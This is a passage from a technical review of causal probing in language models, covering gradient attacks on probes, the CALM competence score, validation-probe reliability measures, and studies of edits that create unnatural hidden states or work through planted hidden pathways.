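Both rules have a minus sign, as in any targeted attack. The paper's formulas have a plus sign, which is correct if the loss is computed for the value the state already encodes. The two versions make the same change when the property has only two values.

### A worked attack

Suppose a hidden state is h = (0.2, −0.1, 0.4), and a linear probe for the subject's number computes the score 2h₁ − h₂, where a positive score means singular. The score is 0.5, so the probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.62. The gradient of the loss for "plural" is 0.62 × (2, −1, 0), which has the signs (1, −1, 0). With ε = 0.2, FGSM therefore lowers h₁ by 0.2, raises h₂ by 0.2 and leaves h₃ unchanged, so the new state is (0, 0.1, 0.4).

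Two language models could both produce this hidden state but differ in their later layers. Each would output a singular verb when its own score is positive.

| | Score | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 2h₁ − h₂ | 0.5 (singular) | −0.1 (plural) |
| Model A | h₁ − h₂ − 0.1 | 0.2 (singular) | −0.2 (plural) |
| Model B | h₃ − 0.1 | 0.3 (singular) | 0.3 (singular) |

The probe decodes the subject's number equally well in both models because it reads the same state in each. Only model A uses the information the probe reads, so only model A changes its verb.

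The probe and model A have different boundaries between singular and plural. With ε = 0.15, the edited state would be (0.05, 0.05, 0.4). The probe's score would be 0.05, still singular, but model A's would be −0.1, so model A would already use a plural verb. Khorasani and colleagues later described this kind of mismatch as a risk of editing hidden states with probes.

The example also depends on the probe giving h₃ a weight of exactly zero, which a trained probe rarely does. If the weight were 0.001, FGSM would lower h₃ by the full 0.2, because it uses only the sign of each gradient component, not its size. Model B's score would fall from 0.3 to 0.1. If h₃ had started at 0.25 instead of 0.4, the score would have fallen from 0.15 to −0.05, and model B would have switched verbs even though the probe barely relies on h₃. A step proportional to the gradient would hardly have moved h₃.

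### What the limit adds

The parse-tree search by Tucker and colleagues had no limit on how far it could move a hidden state. It used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each coordinate, with a learning rate of 0.0001. Each coordinate therefore moved by roughly 0.0001 per step, and one that kept moving in the same direction would pass 0.1 after about a thousand steps, well before the search could stop.

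An unlimited search is especially risky when the probe's loss is cross-entropy. This loss keeps falling as the probe becomes more confident, so the search can continue long after the probe's prediction has changed. The later layers may then receive a state unlike any they normally process, which would make a change in their output hard to interpret. Limiting the size of the edit rules out such large moves and lets a researcher compare edits for different properties at the same maximum size.

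The danger was probably smaller in the parse-tree experiments. A probe that predicts the distance between words has its lowest loss when the distances match the chosen tree, and going past that point would raise it. Tucker and colleagues also report similar results in brief trials that stopped after as few as 50 steps without improvement, so the long searches probably did not cause their findings.

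An L∞ limit of 0.1 still lets a BERT state move by up to 2.8 in L2 norm, and it doesn't restrict which other properties the edit may alter. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no theoretical bound on such side effects, whereas INLP does. They recommend choosing ε by experiment, and using INLP instead when a property is known to be encoded linearly or when a strict bound matters more.

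### Why any differentiable probe will do

Both attacks need only a usable gradient, so the probe can be linear, have many layers or copy the architecture of the language model. This lets a researcher test whether the model encodes the property linearly, which INLP has to assume. The assumption gains support if attacks on a linear probe affect the model's predictions about as much as attacks on nonlinear probes.

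The probe can also read the states of several tokens at once, so it can be used to study relations between words. Suppose two tokens have one-number states a and b, and the property is whether a and b have the same sign. A probe that computes the product ab detects this perfectly, but no linear probe can detect it in general, because either number can be positive or negative whether or not the signs match.

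Suppose a = 0.3, b = 0.1 and ε = 0.4, and the attack tries to make the probe answer "different signs" by lowering the product ab. The product's slope is b with respect to a and a with respect to b. Both slopes are positive, so FGSM lowers both numbers by 0.4, to −0.1 and −0.3. The attack fails because the product is still 0.03.

After three steps of 0.04, PGD reaches a = 0.18 and b = −0.02. Because b is now negative, the slope with respect to a is negative too, so PGD starts to raise a while it continues to lower b. After 16 steps it reaches a = 0.7 and b = −0.3, the best point within the limit.

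FGSM and PGD end at the same corner of the allowed cube when the probe is linear and has two classes, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere. If the probe is nonlinear, the choice of attack can determine whether the edit works.

For PGD, Davies and colleagues compared several step sizes and numbers of steps, and chose 40 steps of ε/10 because this affected the probes' accuracy most consistently across tasks. At first they started each attack at a random point in the cube, as Mądry and colleagues did with images, but the runs for a given state all ended at very similar points for every ε up to 0.3. They then switched to starting from the original state, which had nearly the same effect on average and removed the randomness.

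On images, Mądry's runs had ended far apart. The probes' loss therefore seems to have a much simpler shape over these distances than an image classifier's loss, perhaps because a probe is a much smaller network. This also suggests that FGSM may work well on probes, since it works best when the slopes keep the same signs throughout the cube.

### Fourteen relations between words

To try out the framework, Davies and colleagues used the base versions of BERT and of RoBERTa, which Facebook researchers made by training BERT's architecture for longer and on more text. The tasks came from LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank prompts that tests what language models know. One group of its prompts is based on ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and covers 14 relations between words. For the relation IsA, which links a thing to its category, one prompt is:

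"A laser is a [MASK] which creates coherent light."

The expected answer is "device". Other relations include PartOf, HasProperty and CapableOf. Davies and colleagues randomly split each set of prompts into 80% for training the probes, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for the final test. IsA has about 2,000 prompts, which leaves about 200 for testing.

Each relation had its own probe, a neural network with two hidden layers of 768 units. Its input was a pair of hidden states from the model's last layer, 1,536 numbers in all. One state came from [MASK], and the other from a word that filled the blank in the same sentence. That word was either the correct one, such as "device", or a wrong one taken from another prompt for the same relation, such as "plant". The probe was trained to predict whether the relation held between the two.

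To switch off a relation, the researchers attacked its probe, kept the altered state for [MASK], discarded the altered state for the word, and had the model predict the missing word. They did this on every prompt for all 14 relations. The main results use FGSM with ε = 0.1 and are averages over ten runs with newly trained probes.

An advantage of editing the last layer is that no later layer can restore what the edit removed, whereas later layers did so after some of the deletions by Elazar and colleagues. The model also cannot get the information from another token, because BERT computes its prediction from the final state at [MASK] alone.

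Discarding half of the altered pair makes it less certain that the edit had the intended effect. Suppose the probe's score starts at 0.5, and the attack lowers it by 0.3 through the [MASK] state and by 0.3 through the word's state. The final score is −0.1, so the probe predicts that the relation no longer holds. But if the word's original state is put back, the score can be as high as 0.2, and the probe predicts that the relation still holds. The edit that reaches BERT may therefore not change even the probe's prediction.

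It is also unclear what the probes learned. The correct and incorrect examples came from prompts for the same relation, so a probe did not need to distinguish IsA from PartOf. It could succeed by detecting whether the word suited the sentence or matched BERT's prediction for [MASK], and either method would work for any relation. An attack on such a probe would damage predictions across all the tasks, whichever relation it was meant to target.

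### The competence score

CALM's general formula becomes fairly simple in this experiment. Each prompt has one causal property, its own relation, and the other 13 relations are environmental. The score compares the model's k most probable words before and after each edit:

- When the edit targets the prompt's own relation, a competent model should change all its predictions, so the score is the share of the k words that are new.
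- When the edit targets any other relation, a competent model should change nothing, so the score is the share of the k words that stay the same.

The competence score is the average over the 14 edits, all prompts and every k from 1 to 10. It compares the model only with itself, so it doesn't use the correct answers.

For example, suppose BERT's three most probable words for the laser prompt are "device", "tool" and "machine". After the IsA edit they are "device", "plant" and "colour", which scores 2/3 because two words are new. If each of the other 13 edits keeps two of the three original words, each also scores 2/3, and so does the prompt as a whole.

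Putting some simple patterns of behaviour into the formula shows what the numbers mean:

| What the edits do to the predictions | Score |
|---|---|
| The relevant edit changes them all, and the others change none | 1 |
| No edit changes any of them | 13/14 = 0.929 |
| Every edit changes all of them | 1/14 = 0.071 |

A model that changes all its predictions after any edit still scores 1/14, because it responds correctly to the one relevant edit, so 1/14 is a natural baseline. But a model that never changes its predictions gets a nearly perfect score, even though nothing suggests that it uses the relation. Together, the 13 irrelevant edits have 13 times the weight of the relevant one, so the score mainly measures how stable the predictions are.

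### What Davies and colleagues found

The two models were almost equally accurate, and BERT had the higher competence score:

| Average over 14 relations | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.3099 | 0.3094 |
| Competence | 0.381 | 0.334 |

Accuracy here is the share of prompts for which the correct answer is among the model's k most probable words, also averaged over k from 1 to 10. BERT was more accurate on eight of the 14 relations and had the higher competence score on 12. RoBERTa had the higher competence score on the other two, HasSubevent and MotivatedByGoal, and was also much more accurate on them.

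Davies and colleagues concluded that both models have an intermediate level of competence, and that their behaviour is "in no small part" due to representations of the right property. The average scores don't establish this. BERT's score of 0.381 implies that it lost most of its most probable words, on average, when the researchers switched off a relation that should not have mattered. The loss was 67% if switching off the relevant relation changed all of BERT's predictions, and 59% if it changed none.

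A model that ignored the distinction between relations could get the same score. If every edit, relevant or not, left about 36% of the predictions unchanged, the score would be 0.38. Showing that BERT treats the right relation differently would require comparing the effect of the relevant edit with the effects of the others, which the single average doesn't allow. Later researchers scored the intended change and the side effects separately.

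The score also depends on ε. As ε approaches zero, the edits stop having any effect and every model's score approaches 0.929. If the edits are large enough to replace all the predictions, the score drops to 0.071. Davies and colleagues tried ε values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. They chose 0.1 because larger values did more indiscriminate damage across the tasks, while smaller ones changed the predictions for only a few test prompts. This is a sensible compromise, but the score of 0.381 can only be interpreted together with the ε used to produce it.

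The same problem affects the comparison between the models. The difference of 0.047 would arise if each irrelevant edit replaced about five percentage points more of RoBERTa's predictions than of BERT's. This could happen because RoBERTa relies more on the wrong relations, but it could also happen for reasons unrelated to competence. If RoBERTa's hidden states are on a different scale, or its most probable words are closer together in probability, a change of 0.1 would disrupt its predictions more.

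### Competence and accuracy

Davies and colleagues also tested whether competence predicts accuracy. For each relation, they calculated the difference between BERT and RoBERTa in competence and in accuracy. The rank correlation between the two sets of differences was 0.508 (p = 0.064).

That falls just short of the usual 5% significance threshold, which would have required a correlation of about 0.53. With only 14 relations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.8.

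If it is real, one could compare models on a new task without knowing the right answers, since the score doesn't use them. Training the probes would still require prompts with known answers.

Even a real correlation could come from the model's confidence rather than from competence as CALM defines it. When a model strongly prefers one word, a small edit is less likely to change its first choice, and models tend to be more accurate where they are more confident. Confidence alone could therefore raise both accuracy and the competence score, even if the model made no particular use of the relation.

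### How far the result extends

The causal graphs for this experiment treat the 14 relations as independent. Each prompt has exactly one active relation, and any dependence on another counts as an error. But relations between words overlap in meaning. A person completing "a robin can [MASK]" may reason that a robin is a bird and that birds fly. A model that did the same would use IsA to answer a question about CapableOf, and CALM would lower its score even though the inference is sensible.

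The framework allows more complicated graphs, and Davies and colleagues suggest that one could search for the graph that best explains a model's behaviour instead of fixing it in advance. The score would need different weights for such a search, because with the present ones, a graph that predicted no change after any edit would perfectly fit an unresponsive model, or any model on a task that the edits failed to affect.

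Their graphs also leave out the properties behind the errors that motivated the work. Davies and colleagues suggest that partial competence may explain why BERT's answers change when a prompt switches from singular to plural. This is plausible, but their experiment intervened only on the 14 relations, not on number. Lasri and colleagues had earlier tested number more directly by deleting grammatical number from BERT and looking at its choice of verbs. Davies and colleagues describe that test as an informal version of a CALM experiment.

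The study also doesn't test how a property affects the intermediate layers. At the last layer, the state at [MASK] is almost the prediction itself, so nearly any change to it will affect which words the model ranks highest. An edit there that changes the output is therefore weaker evidence that the model uses a relation in its reasoning than a similar edit at layer 7, where later layers still process the edited state.

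Both models are also small and old by current standards, and they fill in blanks, whereas most language models now predict the next token. The method is not restricted to such models. Davies and colleagues fairly describe CALM as a general framework and the experiment as a case study of it. The experiment shows that FGSM on a nonlinear probe, with a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, can change a language model's word predictions. It is much weaker evidence that the changes came from the relation each probe was supposed to detect.

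## 2022 to 2025: measuring whether an intervention changed only what it should

### Changing the property or fooling the probe

Adversarial attacks work because a classifier's output can change while the thing it classifies stays the same. When FGSM makes a network classify a 3 as a 7, a person still sees a 3. A gradient-based intervention runs the same algorithm on a probe, and the researcher takes the probe's new output as evidence that the hidden state has changed, for example that it now encodes a plural subject. But the attack may only have fooled the probe, as it often fooled the classifier in Kos, Fischer and Song's experiment.

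People can check whether an edit to an image changed only what it should by looking at the image. They can't tell from a vector of 768 numbers whether a subject is plural, so researchers need something else to read the vector. The model's later layers are unreliable for this, because the experiment tests whether they use the subject's grammatical number at all. If BERT still predicts "locks" after the edit, the edit may have failed to change the grammatical number. If BERT switches to "lock", the edit may have changed that or something else that affects the verb.

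### Why probes read correlated properties

It is hard to stop a probe from using properties correlated with the one it is trained to detect. Researchers already knew that a probe will do this when it improves accuracy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that it can happen even when accuracy doesn't improve.

The analysis assumes conditions that are as easy for the probe as possible. The hidden state splits cleanly into two parts. A linear probe can predict the target property perfectly from one part alone, and the other part holds features for some other task. The analysis also assumes that training finds the boundary with the largest margin, the one farthest from the nearest training points. Long training with cross-entropy tends towards the same boundary when the classes are separable. Even then, the probe will put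 some weight on the other features if they also separate the classes among the points closest to the ideal boundary.

For example, let a hidden state be (s, n), where s encodes the subject's number and n the number of the nearest noun, with positive values for singular. The training data contain singular subjects at (1, 1) and (3, −1) and plural subjects at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The score s separates the two classes perfectly, and the nearest points are 1 unit from its boundary. The score s + n also separates them perfectly, and every point is 1.41 units from its boundary. Training therefore favors s + n, so the probe for the subject's number depends equally on the noun's number.

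Deleting this probe's direction with INLP turns (3, 1) into (1, −1) and (−3, 1) into (−2, 2). Before the deletion, n was 1 in both states, so a later layer that reads only n treated them alike. Afterwards, n is −1 in one and 2 in the other, so the layer's output now depends on s, the subject's number. A gradient attack on the same probe has a similar fault, because the slopes for s and n are equal and FGSM therefore lowers n, the noun's number, by as much as s.

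### Deleting a property that a model ignores

Kumar and colleagues then tested INLP on classifiers that did not use the property it was supposed to delete. They trained these "clean" classifiers on data in which the property never varied. A correct deletion should leave such a classifier's accuracy unchanged.

One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property to delete was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". A second detected whether a tweet mentioned another user, and the property was the author's gender. A third detected whether a tweet's sentiment was positive or negative, and the property was the author's race. For each task, Kumar and colleagues varied how often the task label and the property agreed in the data they gave to INLP.

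Whenever the two were correlated, INLP eventually reduced the contradiction classifier to random guessing and both tweet classifiers to below 60% accuracy. The stronger the correlation, the sooner INLP destroyed the useful features.

Stopping INLP early does not solve the problem. In an artificial task, the classifier had to detect number words such as "fifteen", and the property to delete was the sentence's length. When the two properties agreed 80% of the time, the classifier's accuracy began to fall after about seven rounds of INLP. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's output probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the deletion, so INLP had made the classifier more dependent on the property it was meant to remove.

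Kumar and colleagues found related problems when they trained a network against a probe, with the aim of making the property undetectable to the probe. On the contradiction task, the network relied on negation less than an ordinary one did, but still substantially. The same training also caused a classifier that had not used negation to begin using it.

These results undermine the inference behind amnesic probing, because the clean classifiers lost accuracy after the deletion even though they hadn't used the property. Elazar and colleagues deleted random directions as a control, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because random directions are much less likely to contain the correlated features that INLP removes by mistake.

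### Validation probes

Canby and colleagues replied that these criticisms might not apply to causal probing in general. They argued that earlier critics had mostly studied linear deletion, leaving out nonlinear edits and edits that switch a property to another value. They also argued that the critics had tested whether a model could be retrained to use the property, whereas researchers use causal probing to study what an existing model already does. The first point is fair, but the second doesn't fit Kumar's main experiments, which kept the classifier frozen.

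They solved this by judging every edit with a second set of probes, called validation probes. They used 40% of their sentences to train the probes that guide the edits, a separate 40% to train the validation probes, and the remaining 20% for testing. The validation probes supply no gradients to the attack and are not trained on edited states. One checks whether the subject's number changed, and another checks whether the nearest noun's number stayed the same.

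The second check needs a probe that distinguishes the subject's number from the nearest noun's, but the two are correlated in ordinary text. In the test set, the subject was singular in 76% of sentences with a singular nearest noun and in 56% of those with a plural one. Canby and colleagues therefore removed the correlation from the validation probes' training data. They describe no such step for the probes that guide the edits, so Kumar's problem could still make those edits less precise.

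Completeness measures how fully an edit changed the property it targeted. Let P̂ be the validation probe's probabilities after the edit and P* the ideal ones. For an edit that switches the property to another value,

c = 1 − δ(P̂, P*)

where δ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the aim is to make the subject plural, the ideal is 100% plural, and completeness is simply the probability the probe gives to "plural". If the aim is to delete the property, the ideal is an equal probability for each of its k values, and

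c = 1 − (k/(k − 1)) · δ(P̂, P*)

The extra factor keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Selectivity measures how well an edit left another property alone. If P and P̂ are now the probabilities for that other property before and after the edit,

s = 1 − δ(P̂, P)/m

where m is the largest distance from P that any edit could cause. For a property with two values, m is the larger of the two original probabilities. Suppose the validation probe is 90% sure that "keys" is plural before the edit and 60% sure afterwards. The distance is 0.3 and m is 0.9, so the selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9 = 0.67.

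Averaging over the test sentences gives an overall completeness C and selectivity S, and reliability is their harmonic mean:

R = 2CS/(C + S)

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low whenever either one is low. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but almost no completeness, so its reliability is close to 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it about 0.5.

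### The first results, on BERT

The test used sentences from Wikipedia like the one about the boy and his keys. Before any edit, BERT gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in 98.62% of cases. Canby and colleagues compared three gradient attacks (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack), two methods of deletion (INLP and R-LACE) and AlterRep, which pushes the state across a linear probe's boundary. Each method has a setting for its strength, such as ε for the attacks, and they reported the setting with the highest reliability. These are the final-layer figures from the preprint of February 2025:

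| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| PGD | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| INLP | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |

For PGD, the harmonic mean is 2 × 0.734 × 0.390 / (0.734 + 0.390) = 0.509. An ordinary average would be 0.562, which would partly hide the weak selectivity.

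The gradient attacks usually flipped the validation probe's prediction of the subject's number (singular or plural), but they also changed the other probe's prediction of the nearest noun's number. If one of these edits makes BERT change its verb, the researcher can't be sure which change was responsible. INLP disturbed information about the noun's number least, but it left much of the information about the subject's number in place.

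### Raising ε

A larger ε increases completeness and lowers selectivity. The attack can't change the probe's prediction if ε is very small. A very large ε lets it change the target property almost completely, but also moves many coordinates that also encode other properties. Canby and colleagues tried values from 0.005 to 5. At ε = 5, a 768-dimensional state could move by almost 139 in L2 norm.

The effect on the model's verbs is a poor guide to the best ε. In the smallest of the Pythia models, which Canby and colleagues added later, the gradient attacks reduced accuracy most at values of ε above the one with the highest reliability. Completeness was nearly perfect there, but selectivity was much lower. A researcher who picked the ε with the largest effect on the output would therefore pick an edit that changed more of what it should have left alone. Researchers can use validation probes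 to choose ε before looking at the output.

Canby and colleagues also report that more complete methods changed the models' behaviour more, and take this as support for their measure. Some of that pattern follows from what the methods try to do. A perfect switch between singular and plural should make BERT wrong almost every time it was right before, so its accuracy would fall from 98.62% to about 1%. A perfect deletion of the number information should only force BERT to guess. If it always guessed singular, it would still be right 69.8% of the time, the share of singular subjects in the test set. The larger drop after a switch therefore doesn't by itself show that the switch was carried out better than the deletion.

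### Early and late layers

In BERT, gradient attacks were the most reliable methods in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12.

Canby and colleagues suggest that the model encodes grammatical number differently at different depths. The last hidden state is close to the final choice of a word, so information that affects the choice has to be linearly decodable there. Many nonlinear layers follow the middle states, and these could decode a more complicated encoding. A linear edit would then miss part of that encoding, which an attack on a nonlinear probe could reach.

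In the smallest Pythia model, linear methods did better in the first and last layers than in between, which fits this idea. The GPT-2 results don't fit it, because INLP and AlterRep became much less reliable in the final layer.

The comparison is also confounded, because every gradient attack used a nonlinear probe and every other method used a linear one. The attacks also limit the change to each coordinate, while the other methods project the state onto or across a boundary. The attacks' advantage could come from the probe, the limit or both. Running FGSM and PGD on linear probes would help separate these explanations.

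### Results on five models

The version Canby and colleagues published in December 2025 added GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models built for research. The BERT scores stayed the same but turned out to be unusual. The table gives the highest reliability each method reached in the final layer. To save computation, Canby and colleagues ran only three methods on the two largest models.

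| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| R-LACE | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | – | – |
| AlterRep | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| FGSM | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| PGD | 0.509 | 0.980 | 0.943 | – | – |
| AutoAttack | 0.514 | 0.970 | 0.938 | – | – |

On the four new models, the gradient attacks scored at least 0.92 and outscored the linear methods in every layer. Across all five models, the linear methods matched or outscored them only in BERT's last three layers. Canby and colleagues now conclude that nonlinear interventions are "almost always more reliable than linear interventions".

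The larger comparison doesn't support two of the preprint's conclusions. The first, that linear methods are more reliable in later layers, holds only for BERT. The second was that deleting a property is far less reliable than switching it. But the deletion method INLP scored higher than the switching method AlterRep on all three Pythia models, and R-LACE, another deletion method, did so on GPT-2. The gradient attacks still beat every deletion method on every model in the table, so the second conclusion holds for those attacks but not for switching methods in general.

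FGSM, the simplest attack, did nearly as well as the others. It came within about 0.02 of PGD on GPT-2 and Pythia-160M and scored slightly higher than PGD on BERT. This fits the earlier sign that a probe's loss has a simple shape near a hidden state.

High selectivity in this test shows only that an edit left one other property alone, whether the nearest noun is singular or plural. About 83% of the test sentences have no such noun before the verb, so they can't contribute to the score. The edits may also have changed the verb's tense, its meaning or anything else without affecting the score. The framework allows for more properties, and Canby and colleagues say they deliberately chose a simple task to try it out.

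### When the validation probe is fooled too

Adversarial examples often transfer between classifiers, so an attack that fools one probe may also fool the second probe used to check the result. The two probes receive the same hidden states and learn to predict the same labels. When both are nonlinear, they also have similar designs, with one to three hidden layers. These conditions are close to those Mądry and colleagues considered most favourable for transfer.

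Training the two probes on separate sentences reduces the risk but can't remove it, because adversarial digits also transferred between networks trained on different halves of MNIST, especially when the changes to the digits were larger. High completeness could therefore mean either that the edit changed the encoding of number or that it found a weakness both probes share.

Canby and colleagues repeated the layer-by-layer comparison on BERT and Pythia-160M with linear validation probes and got very similar rankings and scores. This is some reassurance, because a linear probe is less likely to share the quirks of the nonlinear probe under attack. But linear and nonlinear image classifiers also shared many of their mistakes, and the check was designed to test something else, whether nonlinear validation probes favoured nonlinear edits.

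The change in the model's verbs is further evidence that the edits affected more than the probes, but this evidence is weak in the last layer, where an edit could fool the model's output layer just as it fools a probe. A direct test would compare the edited state with the model's own states for a matching sentence with a plural subject, such as "the boys with the keys [MASK] the door". If the edit made the subject plural, it should bring the state closer to those states in the ways that later layers respond to.

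Edits that go too far can also raise the completeness score. Canby and colleagues report that a final-layer validation probe identified the subject's number with 97.3% accuracy. On ordinary sentences, the average probability such a probe gives the right answer can't exceed about 0.987, because that probability is at most 0.5 in the 2.7% of cases the probe gets wrong. AlterRep's average completeness of 1.000 on BERT would therefore mean that the edited states looked more clearly singular or plural than unedited ones do.

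Another problem with deletion is that its ideal result may not exist. For example, an English subject is either singular or plural, so a model never has to choose a present-tense verb for a subject with no number. Nobody knows what the model's later layers should do with an internal state that encodes neither.

The correct output for the validation probe after a perfect deletion is also uncertain. Canby and colleagues set the target at 50% singular and 50% plural, arguing that the probe was not trained on edited states and so should not default to the more common answer. But its training data kept the original proportions of singular and plural, so it might well favour singular. If it gave "singular" a probability of 0.698 whenever it found no information about number, a perfect deletion would get a completeness of only 0.60. INLP scored even lower on BERT, at 0.331, so such a bias can't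 fully explain its poor result.

### States the model never produces

An edit can pass both checks and still create a hidden state that no real sentence would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose all the natural states of one class lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre, even though each coordinate has an ordinary value. An L∞ limit can also allow such combinations, because it restricts each coordinate separately.

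Grant and colleagues compared natural hidden states with those produced by three common intervention methods. The first adds the average difference between two classes to a state, and the second replaces a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns which directions in the hidden state carry a variable, then copies the values along those directions from one run of the model to another. All three produced states that differed from natural states more than natural states differ from each other. None of these methods is a gradient attack on a probe, but nothing in FGSM or PGD prevents them from producing such states too.

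An intervention that pushes an internal state outside its normal range is harmless if movement in that direction does not affect the later layers. It is a problem if the unusual state activates a part of the network that is inactive on real inputs, because the model may then give the answer the researcher predicted, but through a mechanism that never operates in normal use.

Grant and colleagues give a small example. A network receives four numbers and has three rectified linear units, which apply their usual cut-off at zero to these sums:

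- unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. Class A's natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B's are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). To turn B into A, the researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
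|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same B state after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The edit works, but only through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural state. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the edit had used the network's normal mechanism for producing class A.

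The same edit can also have effects that appear only when the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the network chooses a third class, C, if a separate signal from the context is strong enough. A signal of 0.8 is too weak on natural states but strong enough after the edit, because unit 3 also contributes to class C.

As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states. In the example this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the score returns to zero. They conclude from this that the unnatural part of the edit caused the change. The test doesn't fully establish this, because the mixture isn't a natural state either, and the network doesn't assign it to class A even though it lies halfway between two states that the network does assign to class A.

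Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem during the search by penalising DAS when its edited states moved away from the average natural state with the desired properties. On a small artificial task, training with only this penalty reduced a measure of the distance between edited and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits still succeeded more than 99% of the time. A similar penalty on a 7-billion-parameter language model reduced the distance without making the edits less successful. They stress that a smaller distance lowers but does not eliminate the risk of activating a silent part of the network.

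### Right answers from planted pathways

Distance from a model's usual activations is a poor warning sign that an edit worked through the wrong mechanism. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway was inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an edit could activate it by pushing the later layers beyond their usual values. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off, and if the model's answer reverted, the edit had worked through the wrong mechanism.

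They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, subject-verb agreement and the choice between "he" and "she". Then they tested whether the distance between an edited state and the nearest natural ones could identify wrong-mechanism successes. They measured this by the probability that a wrong-mechanism success was farther from natural states than a genuine one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probability never rose above 0.62 on either task. On the pronoun task, it was between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine ones.

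Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while genuinely changing the mechanism often takes a larger one. If so, keeping ε small does not guarantee that an edit works as the researcher intends.

Looking at the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each edited input while holding every later neuron within its range on natural inputs that lead to the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. When only the combination of their values was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also accounted for combinations did better in most of these cases, but was still no better than chance for pronouns on Qwen2.5-7B.

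They also found that methods that search for an effective edit tend to find hidden pathways. When they trained DAS on models with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of range, between 81% and 100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mostly on those pathways. On GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in the later layers reduced that share from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%.

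DAS is more likely than an attack on a probe to activate a hidden pathway, because it is trained to change the model's own output. An attack on a probe uses no gradient from the later layers, so it can activate such a pathway only by accident. But nothing prevents such an accident, and a validation probe at the edited layer would not detect it.

Planted pathways show that an intervention can succeed through the wrong mechanism, but not how often this happens. In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range, with one exception. When they barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of the remaining successes on subject-verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B showed signs of the wrong mechanism (49 of 154 in one setting). The same check caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism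 successes when planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination was unusual. The low rates in unmodified models therefore rule out only failures that push neurons out of range. Liu and Chen did not test FGSM or PGD on probes, and it is still unknown how often those attacks succeed through the wrong mechanism.

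## 2026: taking the gradient from the model's own output

An attack on a probe can give misleading results because the probe and the language model may use different directions in the same hidden state. Khorasani and colleagues tried to avoid this with hidden-state driven margin intervention (HDMI), which drops the probe and follows the gradient of the model's own output scores.

### Two words instead of a probe

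For each sentence, the researcher names two words that could come next. The source word is the one the model prefers, and the target word fits the other value of the property. In "The key [MASK] on the table", the source is "is" and the target is "are". The margin is the target's raw score minus the source's, and HDMI changes the hidden state to increase it:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + α · ∇ₕ( z_are − z_is )

Khorasani and colleagues took 30 steps with α = 1. They followed the gradient itself rather than its sign, and set no limit on how far the state could move. When several words would fit, HDMI can add the scores of "are" and "were" and subtract those of "is" and "was".

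At the last layer, each word has a fixed vector w, and its score is w·h plus a constant. The gradient of the margin is therefore w_are − w_is, whatever the hidden state contains, and 30 steps amount to one addition:

h′ = h + 30 (w_are − w_is)

The published comparisons edit the last layer, where every sentence with this pair of words gets the same addition. At earlier layers, the gradient passes through the remaining layers and varies from sentence to sentence.

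Khorasani and colleagues mistakenly describe the PGD of Mądry's group as training a probe on hidden states when they contrast HDMI with older methods. Mądry's group attacked images, and Davies and colleagues later applied PGD to probes.

### Why the source word matters

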